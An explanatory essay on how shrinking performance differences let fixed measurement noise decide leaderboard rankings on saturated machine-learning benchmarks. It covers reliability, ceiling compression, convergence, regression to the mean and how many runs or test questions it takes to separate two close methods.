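# Why Noise Comes to Decide Rankings on Saturated Machine-Learning Benchmarks

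## Benchmarks, scores and what saturation means

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. A method is anything that produces answers to the task, whether a learning algorithm, a trained model, or a model together with the software around it. A simple example is MNIST, a 1998 collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The method has to name the digit in each image, and its score is the percentage of test images it gets right.

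A benchmark's data consists of a training set, which anyone may use freely to improve a method, and a test set, which is used only to score it. A public table called a leaderboard ranks the methods by score. The top method is the state of the art (SOTA), and a paper makes a state-of-the-art claim when it reports a score above every earlier one.

### How research came to depend on scores

Early artificial intelligence research had no shared benchmarks. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer, and such ambitious promises were common. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts how DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of this work, later struggled to tell whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted the Common Task Framework, in which everyone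 works on the same concrete problem with the same public training data, and methods are ranked by how well they do on data none of them has seen before.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, describes two influential benchmark results. In 1987, DARPA's first benchmark for turning speech into text showed that the most advanced AI of the day did no better than plain statistical methods, which contributed to a years-long loss of interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network with eight layers beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into categories, and set off the boom in deep learning. By then, researchers had been routinely ranking algorithms on shared datasets for two decades. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and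 Benjamin Recht, traces this practice to the late 1980s, when the graduate student David Aha put a repository of datasets online for anyone to download.

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advise locking a test set away, because people who can consult it repeatedly will end up fitting their methods to its quirks, which should make their results worth little. Machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, and more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Hardt's essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that the statisticians' warning holds for scores, which do not carry over even to a similar dataset, but that rankings carry over to a surprising degree. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on a deliberately messy substitute dataset, the designs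 ranked in the same order.

That is good evidence that benchmarks can rank models, but the designs compared span nearly a decade of steady improvement, so most of them differed a good deal in quality. It is much weaker evidence about how to rank two methods a tenth of a point apart. Hardt adds that the stability does not extend to the benchmarks now common for language models, which combine many tasks into one ranking. On these, adding weak models can change the order of the leaders.

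The field came to judge research by benchmark results for practical reasons, according to Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. Shared tasks made results comparable across laboratories, let funders see progress, and let researchers avoid arguing about what intelligence is. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the resulting norm that a new algorithm is justified largely by outperforming the state of the art. This rule affects what people choose to work on. Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), observe that if high-status publication requires a record score, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Such research makes small improvements to existing methods, so it requires benchmarks precise enough to detect them.

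### What a score contains

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and that a mathematics benchmark only estimates this. A benchmark score is therefore a proxy, an easily checked signal that people use in place of what they care about.

Take an invented coding agent, a program that repairs faults in software. The value at stake is how often the people who maintain the software would accept its repair, and suppose that is 30% of the time. The benchmark counts a repair as a success when it passes a set of automatic tests. Passing is easier than satisfying a maintainer, so over endless reruns and endless tasks of the same kind the agent would score 60%. That long-run average is its true performance on the benchmark. On the one occasion when somebody runs it, on 500 particular tasks, it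 scores 62%:

62 (reported score) = 30 (value) + 30 (the benchmark's failure to reflect value) + 2 (measurement noise)

The evaluation organisation METR found a gap about as large as the middle figure suggests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR examined repairs by agents from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on the agents' ability because, unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

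Benchmarks also fail to reflect value when test questions have leaked into the training data (contamination) or when the answer key is wrong. These errors are systematic. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows standard measurement theory in calling systematic errors a problem of validity and random errors, which vary each time the same procedure is repeated, a problem of reliability.

Rerunning the agent does not correct a systematic error, such as tests that are too lenient. It does reduce some of the measurement noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Retraining the model with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, adds variation of the same kind. Data noise arises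 because the benchmark contains one particular set of questions rather than another, equally good set.

Wang illustrates data noise with an example that has no prediction noise. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Each model always gives the same answers, so rerunning the test doesn't change the scores. But if new sets of 100 questions are drawn at random from a large pool, and the first model answers half the pool correctly, its score will typically vary by about 5 from set to set. A lead of 2 is therefore not reliable evidence that the second model knows more, and reducing the data noise requires more questions.

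The coding agent's score has both prediction noise and data noise. With 500 tasks and a true performance of 60%, chance gives the score of a single run a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 2.2 points, so the 2 points of luck in the example are ordinary. If the two kinds of noise contribute equally, averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to about 1.6 points, and averaging more runs can't reduce it below about 1.5.

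Proxy error is the part of a proxy judgment that does not reflect the value of a method or paper. It includes measurement noise, flaws in the benchmark, and gaming, which is work that raises the score without raising the value. A flaw affects rankings only if it changes some methods' scores more than others. For example, lenient tests that add 30 points to every agent's score don't change the order, but leaked questions that help one agent and not its rival can reverse it.

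### Spread

Whether a given amount of noise is a problem depends on how far apart the methods are. We measure this by the spread of the group, which is the standard deviation of the methods' true performance. The variance is the average of the squared distances between each method's true performance and the group average. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as performance.

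Four methods with true performances of 63, 69, 71 and 77 have an average of 70. Their squared distances from the average are 49, 1, 1 and 49, so the variance is 25 and the spread, its square root, is 5 points. Some years later the four leading methods might have true performances of 89.3, 89.9, 90.1 and 90.7, with a spread of half a point. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point on both occasions, it grows from a fifth of the spread to twice the spread, even though the measurements are as careful as before.

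Scores on real leaderboards include noise as well as true performance, so their spread usually overstates how much the methods differ.

### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers loosely call a benchmark saturated when it is no longer useful for comparing the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition, in which the top methods' scores are near the benchmark's ceiling and too close together to reliably tell the methods apart. If the scores are that close together but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnating.

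If the five best models all score between 34% and 35% on a hard examination, the task is far from solved. The models may share a weakness, the examination may be too short to separate them, or some of its questions may be faulty. A new kind of model could still score well above the others, which would make the benchmark informative again. If the top scores were already near the maximum, a new model would have little room to stand out.

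A benchmark's ceiling can be below 100%, since a perfect method will still disagree with a wrong answer key. The human score isn't the ceiling either, because Akhtar and colleagues point out that models can pass human level and remain clearly distinguishable from one another. For most benchmarks nobody knows the ceiling, and their saturation index, computed from leaderboards, uses the best score so far as a stand-in. The index therefore detects crowding at the top better than it detects a finished task, because the leaders of a crowded table are always close to the best score so far. They acknowledge that the two are often hard to separate in practice.

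MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, is an example of a benchmark reaching the end of its useful life. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90 on it, and that developers have begun to leave it out, releasing GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 without MMLU scores. Developers may omit a benchmark for other reasons, such as cost, so a missing score does not prove saturation. Still, Lotfi and colleagues judge that the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026.

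Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues write that if the benchmark was a valid test of the task, saturation means the task can count as solved. The best methods now read about 99.87% of MNIST's digits correctly, so for most people who need digits read, it hardly matters which method they pick. But the benchmark is no longer useful for choosing between these methods or telling whether a new one is better.

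SWE-bench Verified shows why the condition about validity matters. It gave a strong signal of progress after its release in August 2024, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommends replacing it because of increasing contamination. Given the leaked tasks and METR's finding about maintainers, high scores on it are weak evidence that software repair is solved.

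### The thesis

When the methods competing on a benchmark become nearly equal in true performance, the same measurement noise accounts for a larger share of the differences between their scores. The ranking at the top then owes more and more to chance, though nobody has cheated and the measurements are as good as they ever were. The thesis goes on to say that this changes how a field treats its own work, in five links:

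1. The spread of true performance falls.
2. Measurement noise of unchanged size weighs more in the comparison.
3. Honest small gains become hard to recognise, for the people who made them as well as for reviewers.
4. Proxies gain influence, since reviewers who cannot tell which improvement is real still have to decide something, and a record score or an impressive-looking appendix is easy to check.
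5. Researchers put their effort where the rewards are, into the proxies.

The formal version comes from You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, a paper of January 2026 about how conferences and journals judge submissions. They write T for the scientific value of a paper and Δ for the proxy error in a reviewer's judgment of it, and define the noise-to-signal ratio as

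r = Var(Δ) / Var(T),

the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value across the submitted papers. They call the fall in Var(T) signal shrinkage. When it happens and the error stays as it was, r rises, and they argue that even careful, well-meaning reviewers will then struggle to pick out honest incremental work.

Some links in this argument are better supported than others. You and colleagues assume that true differences shrink as a field matures; their model does not derive it. If the error does not shrink too, the noise-to-signal ratio r rises by arithmetic. The move towards proxies is a verbal argument about how reviewers behave when evaluation is difficult. You and colleagues do prove that, in their model, researchers abandon truth-seeking work when reviewers check too few claims directly and reward polished proxies too much. But r does not appear in that theorem, so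 the step from a saturated benchmark to a change in what researchers do rests on the verbal argument.

The formal model also differs from the leaderboards because T is the value of a paper, and a method's benchmark performance is at most one part of that value. A paper can describe a method that gains nothing on MMLU and still contain a valuable idea. Scores from real benchmarks can therefore provide a fairly direct test of the first two links, but testing the rest requires evidence about reviewers and authors.

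## Why competing methods draw closer together

The leading scores on a benchmark can crowd together for two reasons. In ceiling compression, the methods still differ in ability, but the test has become so easy for them that they all get nearly everything right. In convergence, the methods have become about equally good. The leaderboard looks the same in both cases, but a harder test will spread the scores out again only under ceiling compression.

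### Ceiling compression

Test theorists often measure ability on a scale that has no top, and use an S-shaped logistic curve to convert ability into a score. In the simplest version, where every question is equally hard, the share of questions a model gets right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the model's ability and d is the difficulty of the questions, both in units called logits. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. Each extra half logit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer, p / (1 − p), by about 1.65.

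The effect on the odds is the same everywhere on the curve, but the effect on the score is not:

| Score of the weaker model | Score of a model 0.5 logits better | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 74% | 82.4% | 8.4 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 |

The better model in the bottom row still makes about 40% fewer mistakes than the other model, which a daily user might well notice, but it leads by less than a point on the leaderboard. Very hard tests also compress scores, because models that get almost everything wrong score about the same.

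Measurement noise also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly than the gap between models. Suppose each model answers its own random draw of 1,000 questions. At 50% accuracy, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from sampling alone. At 98% it is only about 0.6 points, because the score of a model that is nearly always right varies little from one draw to another. The gap therefore falls from 5.5 times its noise to 1.4 times, a fourfold drop, while the gap in raw points shrinks fifteenfold.

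Scores start to compress at a lower level when errors in the answer key put the real ceiling below 100%. Krakauer (2026) fitted S-shaped growth curves to the best scores on five language-model benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The curve for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, levels off at 92%, and the one for MMLU at 94%. If 92% is right, a model that scores 90% on GPQA Diamond is about as compressed as one that scores 98% on a test with a perfect key. But each curve is fitted to at most ten data points. For MMLU, the S-shaped curve fits barely better than a straight line, and for the coding test HumanEval, the same procedure gives a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible.

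You et al. suggest using a benchmark's headroom, the distance between the best score and the maximum, to estimate how much true signal a field has left. They expect yearly gains in the record to vary less as headroom shrinks, and they take this as a sign that Var(T), the variance of papers' true value, is falling. They warn that benchmarks change and that researchers selectively report their best results. The measure also can't distinguish compression of scores near the maximum from convergence of abilities. If every method improved but abilities stayed as far apart as ever, headroom and yearly gains would both still shrink.

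### Convergence

Competing methods converge partly because a paper that sets a record usually explains how, often with code, so the next competitor can start from the record holder's method. Researchers also borrow ideas from other fields. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of text researchers who took up convolutional networks from image recognition, and image researchers who later took up transformers from language processing. Once all competitors have adopted the changes that help a lot, the remaining differences between their methods have little effect on scores.

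Language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer describes a period up to early 2024 when all the laboratories followed the same recipe of larger transformers and more data.

A common recipe doesn't by itself make models equally good, though. In Krakauer's data on eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, a single overall ability score accounts for 92% of the variation in results on four benchmarks, so a model that was better at mathematics was nearly always better at coding and general knowledge too. The models therefore had similar relative strengths, but their overall ability could still differ widely if one laboratory had taken the recipe much further than another. For overall ability to converge, laboratories need similar resources, or the followers have to catch up while the leader slows down.

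The top methods on a leaderboard also get closer together because more methods compete. If true performance follows a bell curve, the best of ten methods leads the second best by about 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the best of a hundred leads by about 0.36. The spread across the whole field doesn't change, but most readers only look at the first few rows.

### The paradox of skill

Baseball has a well-known example of convergence. No major-league player has finished a season with a batting average (the share of official attempts that end in a hit) above .400 since Ted Williams in 1941. In a 2013 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin retells the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's explanation that batters had improved and the differences between them had narrowed. Clubs now recruit from the whole world, and training and coaching are better.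 Gould ruled out night games and long journeys as causes. He also found it implausible that Williams was simply a better athlete than anyone since, because performance has improved in every sport that uses a clock.

A modest drop in the spread of batting averages makes extreme ones much rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the league average is .260 and players' averages follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of .040, about one player in 4,300 will reach .400 in a season. With a standard deviation of .030, about one in 650,000 will, even though the league average is the same.

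Mauboussin calls the general principle the paradox of skill: "as skill improves, luck becomes more important in determining outcomes." More precisely, luck becomes more important because the differences in skill narrow. If every player improved by the same amount, those differences would stay the same and luck would matter no more than before. The paradox therefore depends on weaker competitors improving faster than stronger ones, which tends to happen when recruitment and coaching improve.

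Research methods fit this description fairly well. Open publication does for methods roughly what good coaching does for players, and a benchmark score, like a batting average, combines skill with luck. But there are differences, and they don't all point the same way:

- Batters face pitchers who are also improving, so the average batter's success rate needn't rise. A benchmark's questions stay the same, so scores climb towards a ceiling and compression adds to whatever convergence there is.
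- A batter can't acquire a rival's eyesight, but a researcher can download a rival's code. Methods can therefore converge much faster than athletes.
- Human bodies change slowly, while a new kind of method can appear at any time and be far better than everything before it.

Mauboussin advises people in a very competitive field to look for a field where competitors still differ in skill, or to use an unusual tactic against a stronger opponent. In machine learning, that would mean moving to a newer problem or trying a different kind of method.

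### Diminishing returns to research

You et al. claim that true improvements shrink as a field matures, and cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones et al., 2020) in support. This economics study measures research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The effective number is research spending divided by researchers' wages.

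Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this and related work. Research on corn and soybean yields grew at least sixfold, but yields rose no faster than before. Exceptions include long periods when steady research on cotton and wheat produced steady growth in yields.

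Clancy also describes a 2020 master's thesis in which Besiroglu did a similar analysis for machine learning. Besiroglu measured research effort by the number of people publishing on a topic and progress by benchmark results, with 56 measures for computer vision alone. The number of computer vision researchers grew about tenfold, but progress didn't speed up. This example is closer to our subject than corn is, although on benchmarks with a ceiling, part of the decline in gains per researcher could come from scores being compressed near the ceiling.

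Economists disagree about what such figures mean. An essay published by the OECD points out that constant research on crops has raised yields by constant amounts, and that the growth rate falls only because each increase is a smaller fraction of a larger total. Clancy replies that standard growth models predict a constant growth rate from constant effort, because researchers' tools improve as the economy grows, and that the data contradict this prediction. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that firms now get more patents per unit of research input, but that their growth has declined once patents are taken into account.

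Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, their result is only indirect evidence for what You and colleagues need. It measures the average gain per researcher over time, whereas Var(T) measures how much papers submitted at the same time differ. A lower average doesn't show how evenly the gains are distributed. Suppose 18 teams now produce the progress that one team used to. If each team contributes an eighteenth, their contributions are equal and reviewers have no difference to detect. If one team makes the whole advance and the other 17 achieve nothing, research productivity has fallen just as far, but the successful paper stands out clearly.

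### Has the spread been shrinking?

Ott and colleagues conducted the largest historical survey, collecting results up to mid-2021 on 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. They took the 1,079 record curves with at least five entries over at least a year and sorted them by shape. The record grew fairly steadily in 460 curves, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed flat for a long time before jumping in the other 241.

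About a third of the curves levelled off, but this is weak evidence that methods had converged. Ott and colleagues note that a record can also stop rising because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. Their curves follow only the best score, so they don't show whether other methods were getting closer to it. They also estimate that the database they used contained only about a third of the record results in the literature.

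Krakauer comes closer to the right quantity, with a table of 39 language models released from February 2019 to December 2025 and their scores on 14 benchmarks. The paper defines the discriminability of a benchmark at a given time as

D(t) = the standard deviation of the scores of models released within a fixed window around time t.

A benchmark has saturated when D(t) approaches zero. D(t) is the spread of a group of contemporaries, but calculated from reported scores, which include noise. Krakauer gives no values of D(t) over time, and they would be hard to calculate from the table because more than half of it is empty. The makers of newer models often don't report results on older benchmarks, so scores become scarce just as a benchmark is losing its usefulness.

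D(t) would also be hard to interpret, because models improve so quickly that "contemporaries" is a loose term. Krakauer finds that scores rise by about 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. If laboratories released models evenly over a year and were equally good at every moment, their scores would still have a spread of nearly 10 points on MATH and less than 3 on MMLU, because later models are better. A narrow release window avoids this problem but leaves only a handful of models to compare.

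Direct evidence that true performance converges over time is thinner than confident talk of maturing fields suggests. There are good reasons to expect convergence, and scores clearly bunch up near a benchmark's ceiling. But there is no long series of results that follows the same group of competitors on tests hard enough to rule out compression by the ceiling.

Benchmarks now approach their ceilings quickly. Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning across many disciplines and was made to be very hard for AI. Phan and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, a rise of about 3.5 logits in 22 months.

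At a score of 8%, half a logit of ability made a difference of about 4.5 points, so the exam was too hard to separate models well. It was most sensitive at around 50%. At 74%, half a logit makes a difference of about 8 points, and this shrinks as scores rise. If the best score kept rising at the same rate in logits, it would pass 90% in about seven months, provided the answer key is accurate enough. We can't tell from the best score alone how close the rivals are, but it shows that a benchmark's most informative period can now be very short.

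### How the spread widens again

The spread can also grow. In the previous section's example, the four leading methods all score close to 90, with a spread of half a point. If someone invents a new kind of method that scores 95, the spread of the five rises to about 2 points, and the best method is obvious without statistics. The four older methods are still as hard to rank among themselves as before. When their makers adopt the new idea, all five methods score around 95 and the spread falls again.

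The deep network that won on ImageNet in 2012 is a real example. Ott and colleagues found 241 curves that stayed flat and then jumped, which suggests that smaller jumps like it are common. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* uses a model in which successive improvements to a record tend to shrink according to a power law, and estimates that about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times as large as recent ones. The underlying paper, *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), concluded that machine-learning benchmarks were not yet close to saturation. That conclusion describes the benchmarks of its time, but the point about occasional large jumps doesn't depend on it.

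Language models may have gone through a similar change. From September 2024, laboratories released models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In Krakauer's data, one overall ability score accounts for 92% of the variation in the period of the common recipe, 80% in mid-2024 and 64% after that. Krakauer interprets this to mean that laboratories had begun to specialise, and that models which reason at length gained most on hard mathematics and science. However, the last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer's significance tests don't confirm that a second kind of ability has appeared. The figures also describe how models' strengths differ from one benchmark to another, which can happen without the models being further apart on any single benchmark.

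The closer current scores are to the maximum, the less a new method can widen the spread. On MNIST, even a perfect method would beat today's best by only 0.13 points, and researchers would need a harder test to measure how much better it was.

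## How the same noise takes over the ranking

As the methods on a benchmark perform more alike, noise determines more of their ranking, even though the amount of noise stays the same. A short calculation shows how much more.

### Reliability

Write each method's score as

X = T + E,

where X is the reported score, T is true performance and E is measurement noise. Assume that the noise averages zero and is independent of T, so that good methods are no luckier than bad ones. The variances then add up:

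Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E).

Test theorists use the word reliability for the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) = 1 / (1 + r), where r = Var(E) / Var(T).

Noise accounts for the rest. Here, r is the noise-to-signal ratio from the first section, applied to methods on a benchmark, with measurement noise as the only error.

The correlation between score and true performance is the square root of the reliability:

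Corr(X, T) = 1 / √(1 + r).

You et al. arrive at the same expression for a conference whose reviewers check no claims directly. Their general version multiplies r by (1 − q)², where q is the share of papers whose claims reviewers check. Checking half the papers therefore raises the correlation as much as cutting the error variance to a quarter.

None of these formulas includes the level of performance, so the reliability stays the same if every method improves by 20 points. If a laboratory halves its measurement noise but the spread between methods also halves, it ranks methods no more reliably than before.

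In principle, anyone can measure reliability by running the contest twice, with new seeds and new test questions the second time. The correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability. If the second round reuses the old questions, a method that happened to suit them will do well both times, and the correlation will be too high.

### How often the order is right

Suppose that true performance and noise both follow bell curves. Pick two methods at random. The chance that their scores put them in the right order is

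1/2 + arctan(spread / noise SD) / π,

where the noise SD is the standard deviation of the measurement noise and the arctangent is in radians.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Each pair of methods can be plotted as a point, with the true gap between them on the horizontal axis, the difference in their luck on the vertical axis, and each axis scaled by its own standard deviation. The points form a round cloud in which every direction from the centre is equally likely. The scores put a pair in the wrong order when the worse method is luckier by more than the true gap. These pairs fill two opposite wedges of the cloud. If the spread equals the noise, the wedges take up a quarter of the circle, so a quarter of pairs are in the wrong order. As the spread falls towards zero, the wedges grow towards half the circle, and the share of pairs in the wrong order approaches the half expected from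 a random ranking.

In the following table the noise SD is always 1 point, and only the spread changes.

| Spread (points) | r | Share of score variance from noise | Correlation of score with true performance | Pairs in the right order | Wrong pairs among ten methods (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 4% | 0.98 | 94% | 3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.89 | 85% | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.71 | 75% | 11 |
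| 0.5 | 4 | 80% | 0.45 | 65% | 16 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 94% | 0.24 | 58% | 19 |

When the spread falls from 5 points to half a point, as in the first section's example, noise's share of the variance rises from 4% to 80% (first and fourth rows of the table).

The ranking becomes less reliable gradually, and even in the last row the scores do better than chance. But there is also much less to gain from following them. Someone who picks the top scorer of ten methods gets, on average, a method 7.5 points above average in the first row and 0.09 points above average in the last. Even the truly best of the ten is only about 0.4 points above average in the last row. So for people who just want a method that works, the ranking stops mattering at about the time noise takes it over, though it matters much more to a researcher whose paper depends on being first.

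The percentages are averages over all pairs, but people usually argue about close pairs. With a spread of 5 points, the best of ten methods leads the second best by 2.7 points on average, and scores with 1 point of noise rank the two correctly 97% of the time. With a spread of half a point, the average lead is 0.27 points, and scores with the same noise rank them correctly 58% of the time.

It is hard to tell from a leaderboard's scores which row of the table it belongs to. The scores have a standard deviation of √(spread² + noise²), which is 1.4 points in the third row and 1.03 in the fifth. Between those rows, the true spread falls by three quarters, but the spread of the scores falls by only a little over a quarter. However close the methods become, their scores will still vary by about a point, and a reader who takes those gaps at face value will keep thinking the methods differ meaningfully.

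If the noise is known, subtraction gives an estimate of what lies underneath:

Var(T) = Var(X) − Var(E).

The estimate is poor when there are few methods. Suppose ten scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores gives a true standard deviation of about 0.46 points. But a variance estimated from ten values has a standard error of nearly half its size, so the data fit a true standard deviation of zero about as well as one of 0.9.

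Two of the assumptions matter in practice. The first is that the distributions are normal. The arctangent formula requires this, but the formulas for reliability and correlation hold for any distribution with a finite variance. The second is that E should include only luck that differs between methods. If all the models answer the same questions and those questions happen to be hard, all the scores drop together and the order stays the same. This is why comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their scores on separate tests.

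### Regression to the mean

Noise also affects how to interpret a single score. The computer scientist Eric Neyman gives an example in which a government programme runs trials of 2,000 health treatments. The treatments' true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each trial adds noise with the same standard deviation. The trials are unbiased, so the results of repeating any one of them endlessly would average out to the treatment's true quality. Yet if a treatment scores 4, the best estimate of its quality is 2.

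A score of 4 can come from a treatment of quality 4 with no luck, or from one of quality 2 with 2 points of luck. Treatments of quality 4 are so rare that the second combination is about 55 times as likely as the first. Quality and luck vary equally in this example, so the best guess is that each contributed half of the score.

In general, when both quantities follow bell curves,

best estimate of T = average + reliability × (score − average).

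You and colleagues prove the same result for citations. They assume that a paper's rescaled citation count is its scientific value plus independent, normally distributed noise. The paper's expected scientific value given that count is then the count times the reliability, which is the squared correlation between count and value.

This pull towards the average is called regression to the mean. Take a leaderboard with an average of 90, a noise SD of 1 and a new method that scores 92. If the spread is 5 points, the best estimate of the method's true performance is 91.9. If the competing methods are more alike and the spread is only half a point, the best estimate falls to 90.4, give or take 0.45. Low scores need an upward correction. The correction in points is largest for the most extreme scores, so a record holder's score tends to overstate its true performance (the winner's curse).

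If every score is equally noisy, the correction shrinks the gaps between scores but doesn't change their order, so the method with the highest score is still the best choice. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. In a second version of Neyman's example, half the trials have a noise SD of 3. Their reliability is only 1 in 10, so a treatment that scores 10 in one of them is probably just 1 point better than average. These noisy trials produce nearly all the highest scores, but after correction, the ten most promising treatments almost certainly all come from the less noisy trials.

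Leaderboards mix careful and careless measurements in the same way. Suppose that on the crowded leaderboard, with an average of 90 and a spread of half a point, one team submits a single measurement of 92. Another team reports 91, the average of nine independent measurements, which cuts its noise to a third of a point. The best estimates are 90.4 for the first method and 90.7 for the second, but the leaderboard ranks the first method higher because the second team measured more carefully.

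The correction depends on true performance following a bell curve. If a field occasionally produces a method far better than the rest, the formula shrinks very high scores too much. On the crowded leaderboard, a score 6 points above average would be a one-in-25-million event if all methods came from the same bell curve. A real breakthrough, like the deep network that won on ImageNet in 2012, is a much more likely explanation. Applying the formula anyway would shrink the lead to 1.2 points and dismiss the kind of result a benchmark should detect. Noise can decide the order of ordinary competitors without hiding a method that is much better than all of them.

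### What it costs to tell two close methods apart

Anyone who doubts a small lead can repeat the measurement. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, suggests a formula for researchers to memorise:

runs per method ≈ 16 (σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one run and δ is the true gap. This many runs gives an experiment 80% power at the 5% level. In other words, if the gap is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant difference, and if there is no gap, it has a 5% chance of producing one anyway.

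The 16 in Lehr's rule comes from the noise in an average. If each method gets n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). An observed difference counts as significant when it is more than 1.96 times this standard deviation. For 80% of experiments to find a significant difference, the true gap δ has to be 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7 (σ/δ)², and Lehr's rule rounds the 15.7 up to 16.

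Because the gap is squared, half the gap needs four times the runs. With 1 point of noise, the requirement grows as follows:

| True gap (points) | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 256 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |

The first figure is somewhat too low, because someone with only four runs of each method also has to estimate the noise from those runs.

Two methods picked at random differ by about 1.13 times the spread on average. When the spread is 5 points, a typical pair is 5.6 points apart, and one run of each will usually show which is better. Telling a typical pair apart takes about 50 runs of each method if the spread is half a point, and hardly anyone can afford that when each run means training a large model from scratch.

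Researchers have the same difficulty when they try to improve their own methods. Suppose a change really adds half a point, and the researcher runs the old and new versions once each. With 1 point of noise, the new version will score lower than the old one 36% of the time. A researcher who trusts that comparison will throw away the improvement in those cases, and will keep useless changes half the time.

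Data noise, the luck of which questions are on the test, shrinks only with more questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed and applies it to a hypothetical pair of models. Each model's average scores on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two models' scores correlate at 0.5 because the same questions tend to be hard for both, and their answers have no randomness. Detecting a 3-point gap, again with 80% power at the 5% level, then takes 969 questions. Under the same assumptions, detecting a half-point gap would take about 35,000 questions, and a test the size of MMLU, which has 14,042, could detect only gaps of about 0.8 points or more.

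Miller also calculates how much repetition helps on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. When the models' answers do vary, the smallest gap an evaluator can detect by asking each question once is 13.2 points. Asking each question ten times lowers this to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited repetition would lower it only to 6.6 points, because the test would still have just 198 questions.

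### Whether the noise stays the same

As the previous section noted, the noise in an accuracy score falls near the ceiling, though more slowly than the gaps between scores. The argument so far has held the noise fixed while the spread falls. You et al. reason in the same way when they expect "the same absolute amount of evaluation noise" to carry more weight on benchmarks near their ceiling.

If a model gets a share p of n randomly drawn questions right, its score has a standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, of

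√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a model's score is largest when its accuracy, p, is 50%, and it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 100%. When two models take separate tests, the standard error of the gap between their scores is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors.

Suppose two models each answer a separate set of 10,000 questions, with error rates of 20% and 18%. They make about 2,000 and 1,800 mistakes. Chance typically moves this difference of 200 by about 55, so the second model leads by 3.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence that it is better.

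Some years later the leading models have error rates of 2.0% and 1.8%. The better model still makes 10% fewer mistakes, but the counts are now about 200 and 180. Chance typically moves the difference of 20 by about 19, so the lead is only about 1.0 standard errors and could easily be luck. The gap has shrunk by a factor of ten, but the noise only by a factor of about three. An evaluator would need roughly 120,000 questions to be as sure as before.

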